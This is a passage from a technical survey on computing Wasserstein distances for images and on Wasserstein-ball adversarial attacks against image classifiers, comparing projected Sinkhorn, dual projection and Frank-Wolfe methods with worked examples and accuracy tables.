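Wasserstein distance is slow to compute exactly for large images. Cuturi (2013) explains in *Sinkhorn Distances* that exact methods for general ground costs take time at least proportional to n³ log n for n pixels. A 224 by 224 channel would therefore take roughly 180,000 times as long as a 32 by 32 one. In 2013, computing a single distance between distributions with a few hundred bins could take several seconds.

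Wong and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, limit movement to a five-by-five window. This cuts the plan for a 224 by 224 channel to at most 1.25 million entries, 2,000 times fewer than without the limit. Because the limit only rules out plans, it can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. Overestimating is harmless for an attacker, whose images still lie within the permitted radius. The limit is more awkward in a training loss, because there may be no plan between two images that stays within the window.

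### The Sinkhorn algorithm

Cuturi made optimal transport practical for machine learning by adding entropic regularisation. The new problem is to find the plan that minimises

Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ ln Πᵢⱼ

with the same row and column sums as before. The second term is smallest when the mass is spread evenly over the table, and ε sets how much that counts. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best plan always has the form

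Πᵢⱼ = uᵢ × Kᵢⱼ × vⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = e^(−Cᵢⱼ/ε)

so instead of n² unknown entries there are only 2n unknown factors, one for each row and one for each column. Sinkhorn's algorithm, which is much older than its use here, finds them by correcting the rows and columns in turn.

Take two neighbouring pixels, with x = (0.5, 0.5) and z = (0.8, 0.2). The exact W1 distance is 0.3, because 0.3 of the mass has to move one pixel to the left. Choose ε ≈ 0.43, which makes e^(−1/ε) equal to 0.1. Then K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. The algorithm runs as follows:

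1. Start with v = (1, 1).
2. Correct the rows. Each row of K adds up to 1.1 and should add up to 0.5, so both entries of u are 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.455.
3. Correct the columns. With this u, each column adds up to 0.5, but they should add up to 0.8 and 0.2, so v = (1.6, 0.4).
4. The new v has spoiled the row sums, so go back to step 2 and repeat until the changes are negligible.

| Round | u | v | Mass leaving the left pixel (should be 0.5) | Transport cost |
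|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.455, 0.455) | (1.600, 0.400) | 0.745 | 0.091 |
| 2 | (0.305, 0.893) | (2.030, 0.217) | 0.625 | 0.188 |
| 3 | (0.244, 1.192) | (2.204, 0.164) | 0.541 | 0.267 |
| 4 | (0.225, 1.299) | (2.253, 0.151) | 0.511 | 0.296 |
| 5 | (0.220, 1.327) | (2.265, 0.148) | 0.503 | 0.304 |
| Limit | | | 0.500 | 0.306 |

The final plan sends 0.303 to the left and 0.003 to the right. The exact plan would not make this exchange, but regularisation favours it, so the cost is slightly too high. Stopping early makes the cost too low. After one round it is only 0.091, less than a third of the true distance, because the plan does not yet start from the right image. A program that stops after a fixed number of rounds can therefore report that an image is inside a ball when it isn't.

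Each round consists of two multiplications by K and some divisions, which graphics processors do quickly and for many images at once. In tests on large random distributions, Cuturi found the algorithm more than 100,000 times faster than exact solvers on the same processor, and about ten times faster again on a graphics card. Those timings are from 2013 and use a loose stopping rule, so they are a poor guide to speeds today. The method has lasted, though, and *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, from 2025, gives it two chapters.

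*Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) proves that Sinkhorn iteration approximates the exact distance in time nearly linear in the size of the cost table. That table has an entry for every pair of pixels, so the work still grows with the square of the number of pixels.

Images allow a further shortcut because their pixels form a grid. With squared distance as the ground cost, K is a Gaussian blur, which a program can apply along the rows of the image and then along the columns. For a 224 by 224 channel, this takes about 22 million multiplications instead of 2.5 billion, and the program does not need to store the full table. *Massively scalable Sinkhorn distances via the Nyström method* (2018) reports that an earlier grid-based approach could handle about 100 million points. That approach does not extend to points off a grid, which hardly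 matters for images.

### An image at a distance from itself

Entropic regularisation gives an image a positive distance to itself. In the two-pixel example, the exact plan from (0.5, 0.5) to itself leaves everything in place, but the regularised plan moves 0.045 of the mass in each direction, which gives a distance of 0.091. Cuturi suggested setting the distance to zero whenever the two images are identical. The result satisfies the definition of a distance, but the change is useless for training because the value jumps as soon as one pixel changes.

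The size of the error depends on ε. On pairs of MNIST digits, Cuturi found that the regularised distance stayed about 10% above the exact one even when regularisation was weak. A classifier built on regularised distances between digits still made fewer errors than one built on exact distances, and Cuturi did not consider closeness to the exact distance desirable. The error matters more in robustness research, because a 10% error in the distance is a 10% error in the radius.

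The bias can also pull a training objective towards the wrong image. When ε is very large, the regularised plan no longer depends on distance and spreads the mass from every pixel over the whole target. Suppose the target is a two-pixel image with brightness (0.8, 0.2). Matching the target to itself has a transport cost of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while matching (1, 0) to the target has a cost of 0.2. A program that minimises this cost will therefore move all the brightness into the left pixel. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* describes the general effect for squared distance, where the best match for any picture shrinks towards a single point at its centre of mass.

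The standard correction is the Sinkhorn divergence, which subtracts half of each image's distance to itself:

S(x, z) = OT_ε(x, z) − ½ OT_ε(x, x) − ½ OT_ε(z, z)

Here OT_ε is the transport cost plus ε times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the plan and the fully spread-out plan, whose entries are xᵢzⱼ. The result is zero for identical images and, under mild conditions on the ground cost, positive for all others. But it equals the exact distance only in the limit ε → 0, as the two-pixel example illustrates.

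| ε | Transport cost, x to z | Transport cost, x to itself | Sinkhorn divergence, x to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.306 | 0.091 | 0.148 |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.00005 | 0.257 |
| 0.01 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.296 |

At ε = 0.43 the correction fixes the distance of x to itself but halves the distance between x and z, which was nearly right before. As ε grows, the divergence falls towards 0.09, half the squared Euclidean distance between the two images. The Sinkhorn divergence is therefore a good choice when the minimum must be in the right place, but not when the radius must correspond to a certain number of pixels. Computing it also takes three runs of the algorithm instead of one.

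### When ε is too small

Making ε small would address these problems, but the algorithm then tends to need more rounds, as Cuturi found, and eventually runs into the limits of computer arithmetic. The entries of K shrink exponentially with distance. Opposite corners of a 32 by 32 image are 44 pixels apart, so even at ε ≈ 0.43 the entry for that pair is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Single-precision numbers lose accuracy below about 10⁻³⁸ and become zero soon after that. If all the mass of one image is far from some pixel of the other, the sum for that pixel rounds to zero and the algorithm divides by zero.

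The range of usable regularisation strengths can be narrow. Wu and colleagues tested several strengths in the regularised method of Wong and colleagues. The method worked at 1/1,000 but failed at 1/2,000 on MNIST, and worked at 1/10,000 but failed at 1/20,000 on CIFAR-10. Within the working range, weaker regularisation gave more accurate results but usually took more rounds.

*Computational Optimal Transport* recommends working with logarithms. The program stores f = ε ln u and g = ε ln v instead of u and v, and subtracts the largest exponent in each sum before computing the exponentials, so at least one term is nonzero. In exact arithmetic, the rounds are the same as before. This prevents overflow but doesn't reduce the number of rounds, and each round is slower because it replaces matrix multiplication with exponentials and logarithms.

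*Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2019) uses this form for images of unequal mass as well, with only one extra operation per update. It proves that the algorithm converges from any starting point, which Frogner and colleagues had observed for their version but not proved.

Other penalties avoid the spreading instead of correcting for it. For example, a penalty on the squares of the plan's entries makes many of them exactly zero, as in an exact plan. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* gives the update for this penalty, which sorts each row's entries to find a threshold and so takes more work than a multiplication and a division.

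### Which way is downhill?

The gradient of a Wasserstein distance comes from the dual form of the transport problem. The dual form assigns a number fᵢ to each pixel i of the first image and a number gⱼ to each pixel j of the second, such that fᵢ + gⱼ is never more than the ground cost Cᵢⱼ. The Wasserstein distance (before any root) is the largest possible value of Σ fᵢxᵢ + Σ gⱼzⱼ, where xᵢ and zⱼ are the pixel brightnesses. The values of f that reach this maximum are called the dual potential. If xᵢ rises slightly, the distance changes at the rate fᵢ, so the dual potential is the gradient with respect to the first image.

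The gradient of Euclidean distance is zero wherever the two images agree. The gradient of W1 is the dual potential, which varies gradually across the whole image, by at most one unit per pixel of distance, and its slope shows which direction brightness should move. Computing this gradient exactly is as hard as computing the distance. Frogner and colleagues point out that this requires solving a linear program at every training step, with as many constraints as the transport plan has entries.

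The potential also contains a free constant. Adding 5 to every f and subtracting 5 from every g leaves the distance unchanged, because the two images have equal mass. A training program that used the raw potential might therefore brighten or darken the whole picture by an arbitrary amount. Frogner and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting the potential's average, so that a gradient step leaves the total mass unchanged.

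Under W1, even the differences between prices can be ambiguous. Suppose a row of four pixels is (0, 1, 0, 0) in the first image and (0, 0, 1, 0) in the second. The distance is 1, so f₂ must be one unit higher than f₃. But the price of the black first pixel can be anything from f₂ − 1 to f₂ + 1 without changing the distance. Shifting a little mass from the second pixel to the first moves it farther from its destination and increases the distance, so only f₂ + 1 is correct for this change. If a solver returns f₂ − 1, the training program will calculate that the shift reduces the distance. Such cases are common in MNIST because most of each image is black.

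W1 also has a kink where two images coincide. For two neighbouring pixels, it is the absolute difference in brightness at one of them, so its slope is 1 on one side of the target and −1 on the other. At the target, any value in between can serve as the slope. A training program with a fixed step size can jump back and forth across the kink without settling.

Entropic regularisation removes both problems because it makes the plan unique and the distance smooth. The gradient is ε ln u with its average subtracted, which takes almost no extra computation because Sinkhorn's algorithm has already computed u. However, this is the gradient of the regularised distance, not the exact one. In the two-pixel example, moving brightness from left to right in the first image raises the exact distance at a rate of 1 and the regularised distance at a rate of 0.79. Also, ln u is undefined at black pixels, where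 u is zero. Cuturi drops these pixels from the computation, while the logarithmic form of the algorithm can compute their dual variables from those of the other image.

### Cheaper substitutes

The sliced Wasserstein distance that He and colleagues use on the contents of patches also works on pixel positions. It projects the mass of both images onto lines in many directions, computes the transport on each line, which is easy, and averages the results. The computation time grows only slightly faster than the number of pixels.

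Each projection loses some information. If an image shifts by s pixels, its projection onto a line perpendicular to the shift doesn't change, and the W1 distance averaged over all directions is about 0.64s instead of s. This factor depends on the perturbation, so multiplying by a constant doesn't correct it in general. With too few directions, the projections can miss a change entirely. For example, two white pixels on one diagonal of a two-by-two square have the same horizontal and vertical projections as two on the other diagonal, although the W1 distance between the two images is 1 (for a total mass of 1).

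Images have only two dimensions, so a moderate number of directions is enough. Slicing is much harder to apply to distances between datasets, where each image is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and most random directions reveal little. *(q,p)-Wasserstein GANs* (Mallasto, Frellsen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image generator trained with a sliced distance. In theory, the generator needed no second network to judge its output, but in practice its inventors trained one to choose useful directions.

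Wavelet-based distances avoid solving a transport problem. Shirdhonkar and Jacobs's 2008 version splits the difference between two images into patterns at several scales, from the whole frame down to neighbouring pixels, and adds up their strengths, giving more weight to the coarse patterns. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of pixels, and the result agrees with W1 up to constant factors.

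Those factors can be large. The simplest wavelets compare the left half of a row with the right half, then each quarter with its neighbour, and so on. In a row of four pixels, moving mass from the first pixel to the second keeps it in the left half, while moving it from the second to the third takes it across the middle. The second move counts as three times as large, although both cover one pixel. Smoother wavelets reduce this difference. It may not matter for a rough comparison of images, but a radius defined this way would permit larger shifts in some parts of an image than in others.

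Linearised transport saves work when there are many images to compare. It picks one reference image, computes the plan from the reference to every other image, and records where each unit of the reference mass ends up. The distance between two images is then the Euclidean distance between the two records. A thousand images need 1,000 plans instead of the 499,500 it would take to compare every pair. The result is never smaller than W2, because routing mass through the reference is one possible way to transport it, but it can be larger when the reference is a poor intermediate stop. Adversarial training gains little from this, since it produces new images at every step and each would need a new plan. (The wave formula for small changes under W2 is also a linearisation, and it needs no plans at all.)

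### The wrong ground cost

All these methods try to compute transport faster or more smoothly. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) study the distance between datasets and argue that computing it more accurately doesn't help if the ground cost is wrong.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one neural network to produce images and a second to distinguish them from real ones. In a Wasserstein GAN, the second network is meant to estimate the W1 distance between the generated and real images, and the first is trained to reduce that distance. The second network serves as the dual potential, and a gradient penalty keeps it from changing too steeply. The ground cost between two images is their Euclidean distance.

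Stanczuk and colleagues first showed that the network estimates the distance poorly. For two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the exact distance was 41.21, but the network's estimate was only about a tenth of that after 300,000 training steps. They then tried another training method, which estimates the distance between small batches of images very accurately. The faces it generated were blurred, while those from the inaccurate method looked realistic.

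In one experiment, researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between different batches of images and random batches of real face photographs. A batch that repeated the average of all the faces, which is a blur, was at a distance of 47.91. A batch of typical faces from a clustering method, also blurred, was at 39.44. Another batch of real photographs was farther away than either, so a generator that produced perfect photographs would get a worse score than one that produced the same blur every time.

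Euclidean distance explains much of this result. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen images is twice that between an image and the overall mean, so the mean is closer to a typical photograph than another photograph is. Transport can pair each image with its best match in the other batch, but among a few dozen faces even the best match is usually not very close.

Small batches are another possible explanation. With enough images, the distance between two sets of real photographs would be near zero, so blurred images would no longer be closer to real photographs than other real photographs are. But Stanczuk and colleagues estimate that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples, even for simple random data with 20 dimensions. They therefore switched to the Sinkhorn divergence, which needs far fewer samples when ε is large. With ε = 100, 500 samples of the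 same simple data brought the distance close to zero. Generators trained with the Sinkhorn divergence still produced blurred faces at every ε they tested.

This supports their conclusion that the Euclidean ground cost is the cause, but does not prove it. No run removed both problems, because the sampling error remains at small ε and the Sinkhorn divergence is no longer close to the Wasserstein distance at large ε. They did not repeat the experiment with a better ground cost, and they present their explanation as a conjecture.

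Mallasto and colleagues changed the ground cost, training generators on CIFAR-10 with either Euclidean distance or the 1-norm between images. They scored the results with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated and real images through the features of a neural network (lower is better). Switching from Euclidean distance to the 1-norm improved the score from 100.0 to 80.7 under W1, but only from 82.5 to 78.7 under W2. On MNIST, the 1-norm gave sharper digits but also more malformed ones. The ground cost clearly affects the result, but the 1-norm, like Euclidean distance, compares images pixel by pixel and ignores how far apart the pixels are.

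Using W1 between images as the ground cost would account for position. But for two batches of 64 images, each training step would require solving 4,096 transport problems before the batches could be compared.

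## How is the most damaging image within a Wasserstein ball found?

To compute a Wasserstein distance, a program takes two given images and finds the plan that turns one into the other with the least total movement of pixel mass. An attacker has only the original image and must search the ball for the image that gives the classifier the highest loss. In practice nobody can find this image with certainty, because a neural network's loss has many local peaks. Every method below returns an image with high loss, but possibly not the highest. Accuracy under an attack is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and better searches can lower that limit, as they did on CIFAR-10, from 86% to 3% within about a year.

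### Projection needs its own search

In projected gradient descent, each gradient step gives an image w, and projection replaces it with the nearest image z inside the ball. Wasserstein distance defines the ball, but "nearest" still means nearest in Euclidean distance.

For pixel norms, z has a simple formula. For a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around x, the attacker has to solve

minimise ½‖w − z‖² over z and Π, with row sums x, column sums z and Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ε

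The unknowns include a transport plan Π, because z is inside the ball only if some plan from x to z has a transport cost of at most ε.

With two pixels, the projection is easy to see. If x = (0.5, 0.5), the gradient step gives w = (0.8, 0.2) and the radius is 0.1, then the projection is z = (0.6, 0.4), which moves 0.1 of the mass one pixel to the left. For an MNIST digit, the full transport plan has 784² = 614,656 entries, and the attacker needs a new projection after every gradient step. Wong and colleagues considered general-purpose solvers far too slow for this.

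### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues borrowed Cuturi's solution and added entropic regularisation, γ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ ln Πᵢⱼ, to the squared distance. (In this section ε is always the radius and γ the strength of the regularisation.) Setting the derivatives to zero gives

Πᵢⱼ = e^(αᵢ) × e^(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) × e^(βⱼ) and zⱼ = wⱼ − γβⱼ

The numbers α, β and ψ are dual variables, one for each constraint. The algorithm, called projected Sinkhorn, updates them in turn:

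1. **α has one entry for each pixel of the original image.** Its update rescales the rows of the plan so that they add up to x, exactly as in the ordinary Sinkhorn algorithm.
2. **β has one entry for each pixel of the new image.** The ordinary algorithm knows in advance what each column should add up to. Here the target is the unknown zⱼ, which itself depends on βⱼ. Raising βⱼ puts more mass in column j and lowers the target, so exactly one value makes the two agree. Computing it requires the Lambert W function, the inverse of t × eᵗ.
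3. **ψ is a single number, the price of transport.** If the current plan costs more than ε, the update raises ψ, which shrinks the entries for long moves. If the plan costs less, the update lowers ψ, but never below zero. There is no formula for the best value, so the algorithm takes one Newton step, a correction based on slope and curvature.

Each round takes eight operations on the full table, compared with two for the ordinary algorithm.

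Wong and colleagues point out that z is still inside the true ball once the algorithm has converged, because the regularisation doesn't remove the cost limit on the plan. The only error is that z may not be the point in the ball nearest to w.

That error can be large. In the two-pixel example with γ = 1, the regularised answer is about (0.543, 0.457) instead of (0.6, 0.4). The plan uses the whole budget of 0.1 by moving 0.072 to the left and 0.028 to the right, but these moves partly cancel, so the image ends up only 0.043 from the original.

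A strength of 1 is far above the values used in practice, but the same problem occurs at much lower strengths in larger images, where each pixel holds little mass. If the gradient step changes every pixel of an evenly grey 28 by 28 image with a total mass of 1 by a tenth of its value, half the squared distance between x and w is about 0.000006. Using a radius of 0.1 to move mass from each pixel to its four neighbours lowers the regularisation term by about 0.0005, even at γ = 1/1,000. This is about seventy times the reduction that matching w perfectly could give, so at the minimum nearly all of the allowed transport goes to exchanges between neighbours.

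Wong and colleagues saw this effect when they tried several regularisation strengths on MNIST. Strong regularisation badly blurred the projected digits. The attack found no adversarial examples at γ = 1 or γ = 1/10, and hardly any at γ = 1/100. They settled on γ = 1/1,000 for MNIST and γ = 1/3,000 for CIFAR-10.

At these settings, the attack fooled a standard MNIST classifier on 50% of the digits at a radius of 0.5 and on 94% at a radius of 1. Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification, which often defeats attacks on MNIST, helped only marginally. Rounding removes faint noise, but it can't restore a stroke whose brightness has mostly moved to the next pixel. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled a standard classifier on 25% of the images at a radius of 0.01 and on 97% at 0.1.

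### Five-by-five windows

Projected Sinkhorn would still be too slow for training with the full transport plan, so Wong and colleagues let each pixel's mass move only within a five-by-five window. With at most 25 destinations per pixel, the computation per round grows in proportion to the number of pixels instead of its square. Every window uses the same 25 ground costs, so the program can apply them with the fast routines that neural networks use for image filters. On CIFAR-10, a projection took 30 to 40 rounds, and each round took about 0.02 seconds for 100 images.

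Hu and colleagues note that the windows rule out shifts of more than two pixels. Taking more gradient steps doesn't help, because each projection measures the plan from the original image. Even a ball of radius 0.1 contains images that the windows exclude, such as those in which 1% of the mass has moved ten pixels, because a window's corners are only 2.8 pixels from its center.

Wong and colleagues tested whether window size matters. With three-by-three windows, the attack lowered a standard MNIST classifier's accuracy no further than 2.8%, at a radius of 1.83. Larger windows all gave similar results. This is only weak evidence that five-by-five windows are large enough, because the attack rarely reached the edge of the ball.

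### Keeping the pixels valid

Clipping pixels that are brighter than white can push an image out of the Wasserstein ball. This caused little trouble for the attack by Wong and colleagues, which often used less than half of the ball's radius. The stronger attacks by Hu and colleagues reached the edge of the ball, so they needed another way to handle overly bright pixels.

Hu and colleagues project directly onto the part of the ball that satisfies their rule on total mass and pixel values. This adds a fourth dual variable, φ, with one entry per pixel. If a pixel would be brighter than white, its entry rises just enough to hold it at white, and the excess mass has to go elsewhere. The entry is zero for any pixel below white. The algorithm stops only when the plan's transport cost exceeds the radius by at most 1% and the total mass is off by at most 1%.

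The extra constraint increased the attack's running time on the MNIST test set from 34 minutes to 78. Hu and colleagues reduced it to 38 minutes by starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous one, since successive gradient steps require solving almost the same projection problem.

Hu and colleagues also changed the gradient step. Wong and colleagues had used only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel that barely affected the loss changed as much as the pixel that affected it most. Hu and colleagues made each change proportional to the gradient and took larger steps, in which a single pixel could gain or lose up to 6% of the total mass. The table shows the average radius needed to fool a standard MNIST classifier.

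| Attack | Average radius needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with clipping | 0.443 | 34 minutes |
| Projection onto the correct set | 0.460 | 38 minutes |
| The same, with the new gradient step | 0.135 | 38 minutes |

The gradient step alone made the attack more than three times as efficient, so the 2019 attack had a weakness besides regularisation. To separate the effects of step size and direction, Hu and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained. At a radius of about 0.13, larger steps lowered its accuracy from 94% to 88%, and making them proportional to the gradient lowered it to 39%. Steps much larger than 6% caused numerical problems in the Sinkhorn rounds.

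### Searching over transport plans

Wu and colleagues took a different approach and removed the regularised projection altogether. They search for a transport plan instead of an image:

maximise the loss of the image with pixels zⱼ = Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ, with Π ≥ 0, row sums x and Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ε × total mass

The two problems are equivalent because every image in the ball comes from some plan within the budget. The new constraints are simpler because the column sums are no longer fixed and, apart from the budget, each row can be handled separately. The entry Πᵢⱼ affects the loss only through pixel j, which receives the mass, so the gradient with respect to Πᵢⱼ equals the gradient with respect to pixel j.

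A gradient step now produces a table G that is usually not a valid plan, and the attacker needs the nearest valid one. Wu and colleagues first tried to project onto the row constraints and the budget alternately, with a correction after each projection (Dykstra's algorithm), but this converged slowly. Their faster method, dual projection, needs only one dual variable, a price λ for each unit of transport cost:

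1. Choose a price and subtract λ × Cᵢⱼ from every entry of G.
2. Replace each row by the nearest row that has no negative entries and adds up to xᵢ. Sorting the row's entries gives the exact answer.
3. Add up the transport cost of the resulting plan. If it is over the budget, the price was too low. If it is under, the price was too high or just right.
4. Halve the range of possible prices and repeat.

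Take the image (0.5, 0.5) again, with a radius of 0.1, and suppose that the loss rises only with the brightness of the left pixel. A gradient step of 0.4 adds 0.4 to both entries of the transport plan for mass that ends up in the left pixel. If the penalty on moving mass is 0, the nearest valid plan moves 0.2 from right to left, which is twice what the radius allows. If the penalty is 0.4, nothing moves. A penalty of 0.2 moves 0.1, which gives the image (0.6, 0.4). No mass moves from left to right, so all the movement the radius allows goes toward raising the loss.

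Halving the range of transport penalties about 15 times was enough in all the reported experiments, because the range starts only two or three units wide. The program uses the upper end of the final range, which guarantees the transport plan stays within the Wasserstein limit.

To check the projection, Wu and colleagues generated two random 20 by 20 images with a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 between them and projected one onto balls centered on the other. With a radius of 0.5, the projected image should be exactly 0.5 from the center. With a radius of 1, the image is already inside the ball, so the projection should leave it unchanged.

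| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.500 | 0.797 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, strongest regularisation tested | 0.267 | 0.356 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, medium | 0.402 | 0.498 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, weakest that ran | 0.437 | 0.555 |
| Search over plans | 0.500 | 0.797 |

The last column shows that projected Sinkhorn pulled an image that needed no projection towards the centre of the ball, by more than half the distance at the strongest setting. In an attack, this happens after every gradient step. If the steps are small, each projection undoes more than the step achieved, and the search stays close to the original image. Wu and colleagues confirmed this on real classifiers, where projected Sinkhorn made almost no progress with small steps and needed steps so large that the loss fluctuated.

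### Frank-Wolfe

Wu and colleagues also developed an attack that uses the Frank-Wolfe method, from 1956, and needs no projection. The method approximates the loss around the current plan with a linear function and finds the allowed plan that maximizes this approximation. It then moves the current plan part of the way towards that plan, in steps that gradually shrink. The search stays within the ball because a weighted average of two plans within the budget is also within the budget.

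Finding the best plan for the straight-line approximation again reduces to finding a single penalty on moving mass, but that penalty may not determine how much mass to move. Suppose that a white pixel has a black neighbour, and the attacker would like to move all the mass across, but the Wasserstein limit allows only half of it to move. At the correct penalty, moving the mass and leaving it in place are equally good, so a rounding error could move all of it, which is twice the permitted amount.

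A small amount of entropic regularisation solves this problem by making the transport plan unique. When the multiplier on the transport cost is correct, the regularised plan splits the mass evenly, which is the right answer here. Regularisation does less harm in this method than in projected Sinkhorn, because it only makes the choice of direction slightly less exact, and weakening it doesn't increase the number of rounds.

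The Frank-Wolfe step was two to three times faster than dual projection and worked with a standard schedule of step sizes. Dual projection gave slightly stronger attacks, but only after Wu and colleagues tuned the step size for each dataset. On their main graphics processor, a round of dual projection was five to seven times faster than a round of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This speedup over projected Sinkhorn depends on the hardware, and it disappeared for ImageNet photographs on another processor.

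### How strong are the attacks?

The table shows the accuracy of standard classifiers under each attack. Without an attack, they correctly classify 98.9% of images on MNIST, 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 photographs.

| Dataset and radius | Projected Sinkhorn, 2019 setting | Projected Sinkhorn, weakest regularisation that ran | Dual projection | Frank-Wolfe |
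|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5% | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.0% | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | – | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Wu and colleagues highlight that accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.005 fell from 65.6% under the old attack to 3.4% under the new ones. The comparison favours the old attack, because they had already improved it by weakening the regularisation. With the regularisation that Wong and colleagues used, accuracy was still 85.7%. The old attack was also allowed to exceed the limits on pixel values, which the new ones had to respect.

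The difference matches how much of the ball each attack uses. On 100 MNIST digits, with a ball of radius 0.5, projected Sinkhorn produced images at an average distance of only 0.11 from the originals, compared with 0.44 for dual projection.

The limits on pixel values matter a lot on MNIST, where the strokes are already white. Without them, dual projection produced pixels up to four times as bright as white and cut accuracy at a radius of 0.1 to 42.6%, compared with 63.4% when the limits were enforced. Wu and colleagues enforce the limits once, at the end, with a separate, slower projection. Hu and colleagues enforce them at every step, which in principle lets the search adapt to them. Neither team tested its attack against the other's, so it is unclear which is stronger.

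In an evenly lit CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.005 is only enough to move about 15 of the 3,072 colour values entirely into neighbouring pixels. Shifting a white object on a black background by one pixel requires a radius 200 times as large.

### Outlines and specks

Wong and colleagues' perturbations followed the shapes in the picture, while infinity-norm perturbations also changed the background. Wu and colleagues found that heavy regularisation made the perturbations follow the shapes. Wong and colleagues had presented this effect as a property of Wasserstein distance and a sign that the distance leads to more natural attacks.

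The exchange between neighbours that uses up the budget blurs the image slightly. Suppose the row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) continues with white pixels on the left and black ones on the right, and each pixel gives a tenth of its mass to each neighbour. Inside the white part, every pixel receives as much as it gives away, so nothing changes. At the edge, the last white pixel drops to 0.9 and the first black one rises to 0.1. The perturbation is zero everywhere except along the edge, so it looks like a drawing of the object's outline.

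Wu and colleagues tested this by turning up the regularisation in their own Frank-Wolfe attack. The outlines appeared at a strength of 10. At the usual 1/1,000, the attack changed only a few pixels, and the changes did not follow the shapes in the image. Dual projection, which uses no regularisation, also changed only a few pixels.

Part of the original observation still holds for MNIST. Black pixels have no mass to move, and with five-by-five windows, mass can reach them only from a stroke at most two pixels away, so any attack of this kind leaves most of the background unchanged. This restriction largely disappears on photographs, where nearly every pixel has some brightness.

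The finding weakens one of the arguments for Wasserstein balls. They contain small shifts and rotations at a large enough radius, but an attacker who searches them properly finds scattered specks at a far smaller radius. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a smoothness constraint, since in a shift all the mass moves in the same direction. One could limit how much the movements in a plan vary, but this constraint isn't convex, so it doesn't fit the existing projection methods. They also suggest blurring the gradient before each step, which is easier, but they tested neither idea.

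### Attacks since 2021

Later attacks have mostly tried to reduce the computation the search needs. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) replaces the transport plan with a flow, which lists how much mass passes between each pair of neighbouring pixels. Levine and Feizi introduced this description in 2019 to prove robustness. If the ground cost is the number of horizontal and vertical steps, W1 is the smallest possible total of the flows, ignoring their direction. An MNIST image needs only 1,512 flow values, compared with 614,656 entries in a full plan. Mass can also travel any distance by passing from pixel to pixel, so the method needs no window.

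The attack then runs projected gradient descent on the flow. The projection has to keep the total flow within the radius and every pixel at zero or above, which is a much smaller problem than projecting onto the ball of images. With each attack limited to 30 steps, the flow attack was about 160 times faster than the 2019 attack by Wong and colleagues, but its perturbations were about 1.2 times as large. Wegel and colleagues describe these as first experiments, not a thorough evaluation. Since Hu and colleagues needed less than a third of the 2019 attack's radius on MNIST, the flow attack is probably much weaker than the best attacks from 2020, at least in this form.

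Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense* uses unbalanced transport, which lets mass appear or disappear with a penalty. The attack needs no window and takes ten gradient steps with ten Sinkhorn rounds each. It took 3.2 minutes on the MNIST test set, compared with 43 minutes for the attack by Hu and colleagues on the same type of processor. Subramanyam's attack reduced the accuracy of standard classifiers to 1.7% on MNIST and 0% on CIFAR-10.

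These figures don't show that the attack is stronger. Subramanyam notes that the distances aren't comparable with those of the earlier attacks, because the total mass can change. A radius of 0.2 in this measure may allow changes that the earlier balls exclude. The comparison with pixel-norm attacks has the same problem, because their limit is also 0.2 but in different units.

*Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) uses a different kind of search. It changes the internal features of a network that generates images, instead of the pixels, to find the adversarial image closest to the original. On 90 images, minimising Wasserstein distance gave smaller Wasserstein distances than minimising Euclidean distance did, as one would expect. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies Wasserstein attacks to signals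 that vary over time, for which it found no earlier ones.

Dataset-level Wasserstein attacks, which don't move brightness between pixels, can also greatly reduce accuracy. In experiments by Le and colleagues, one robust CIFAR-100 classifier was 39% accurate when the change to each image was limited to 8/255 in the infinity norm, and 2% accurate when that limit applied only to the average over all images.

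The 2019 attack by Wong and colleagues also remained in use after stronger ones had appeared. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) studies methods that reconstruct a perturbation from the attacked image, and tests them against this attack on ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.1. The methods performed worse on it than on the pixel-norm attacks they had been trained on. The exact attacks produce sparse perturbations instead of blurred outlines, so this test doesn't show how well the methods would work against them.

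## Does training against Wasserstein perturbations make classifiers robust?

Training on Wasserstein perturbations makes a classifier more resistant to them, provided the attack used in training is strong. It has done little to make classifiers resist shifts and rotations, which were much of the reason for choosing the distance. The Wasserstein balls researchers train on are too small to contain such changes. Within these balls, classifiers trained on ordinary infinity-norm noise seem to be about as robust as those trained on Wasserstein perturbations.

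### The first result and the stronger attacks

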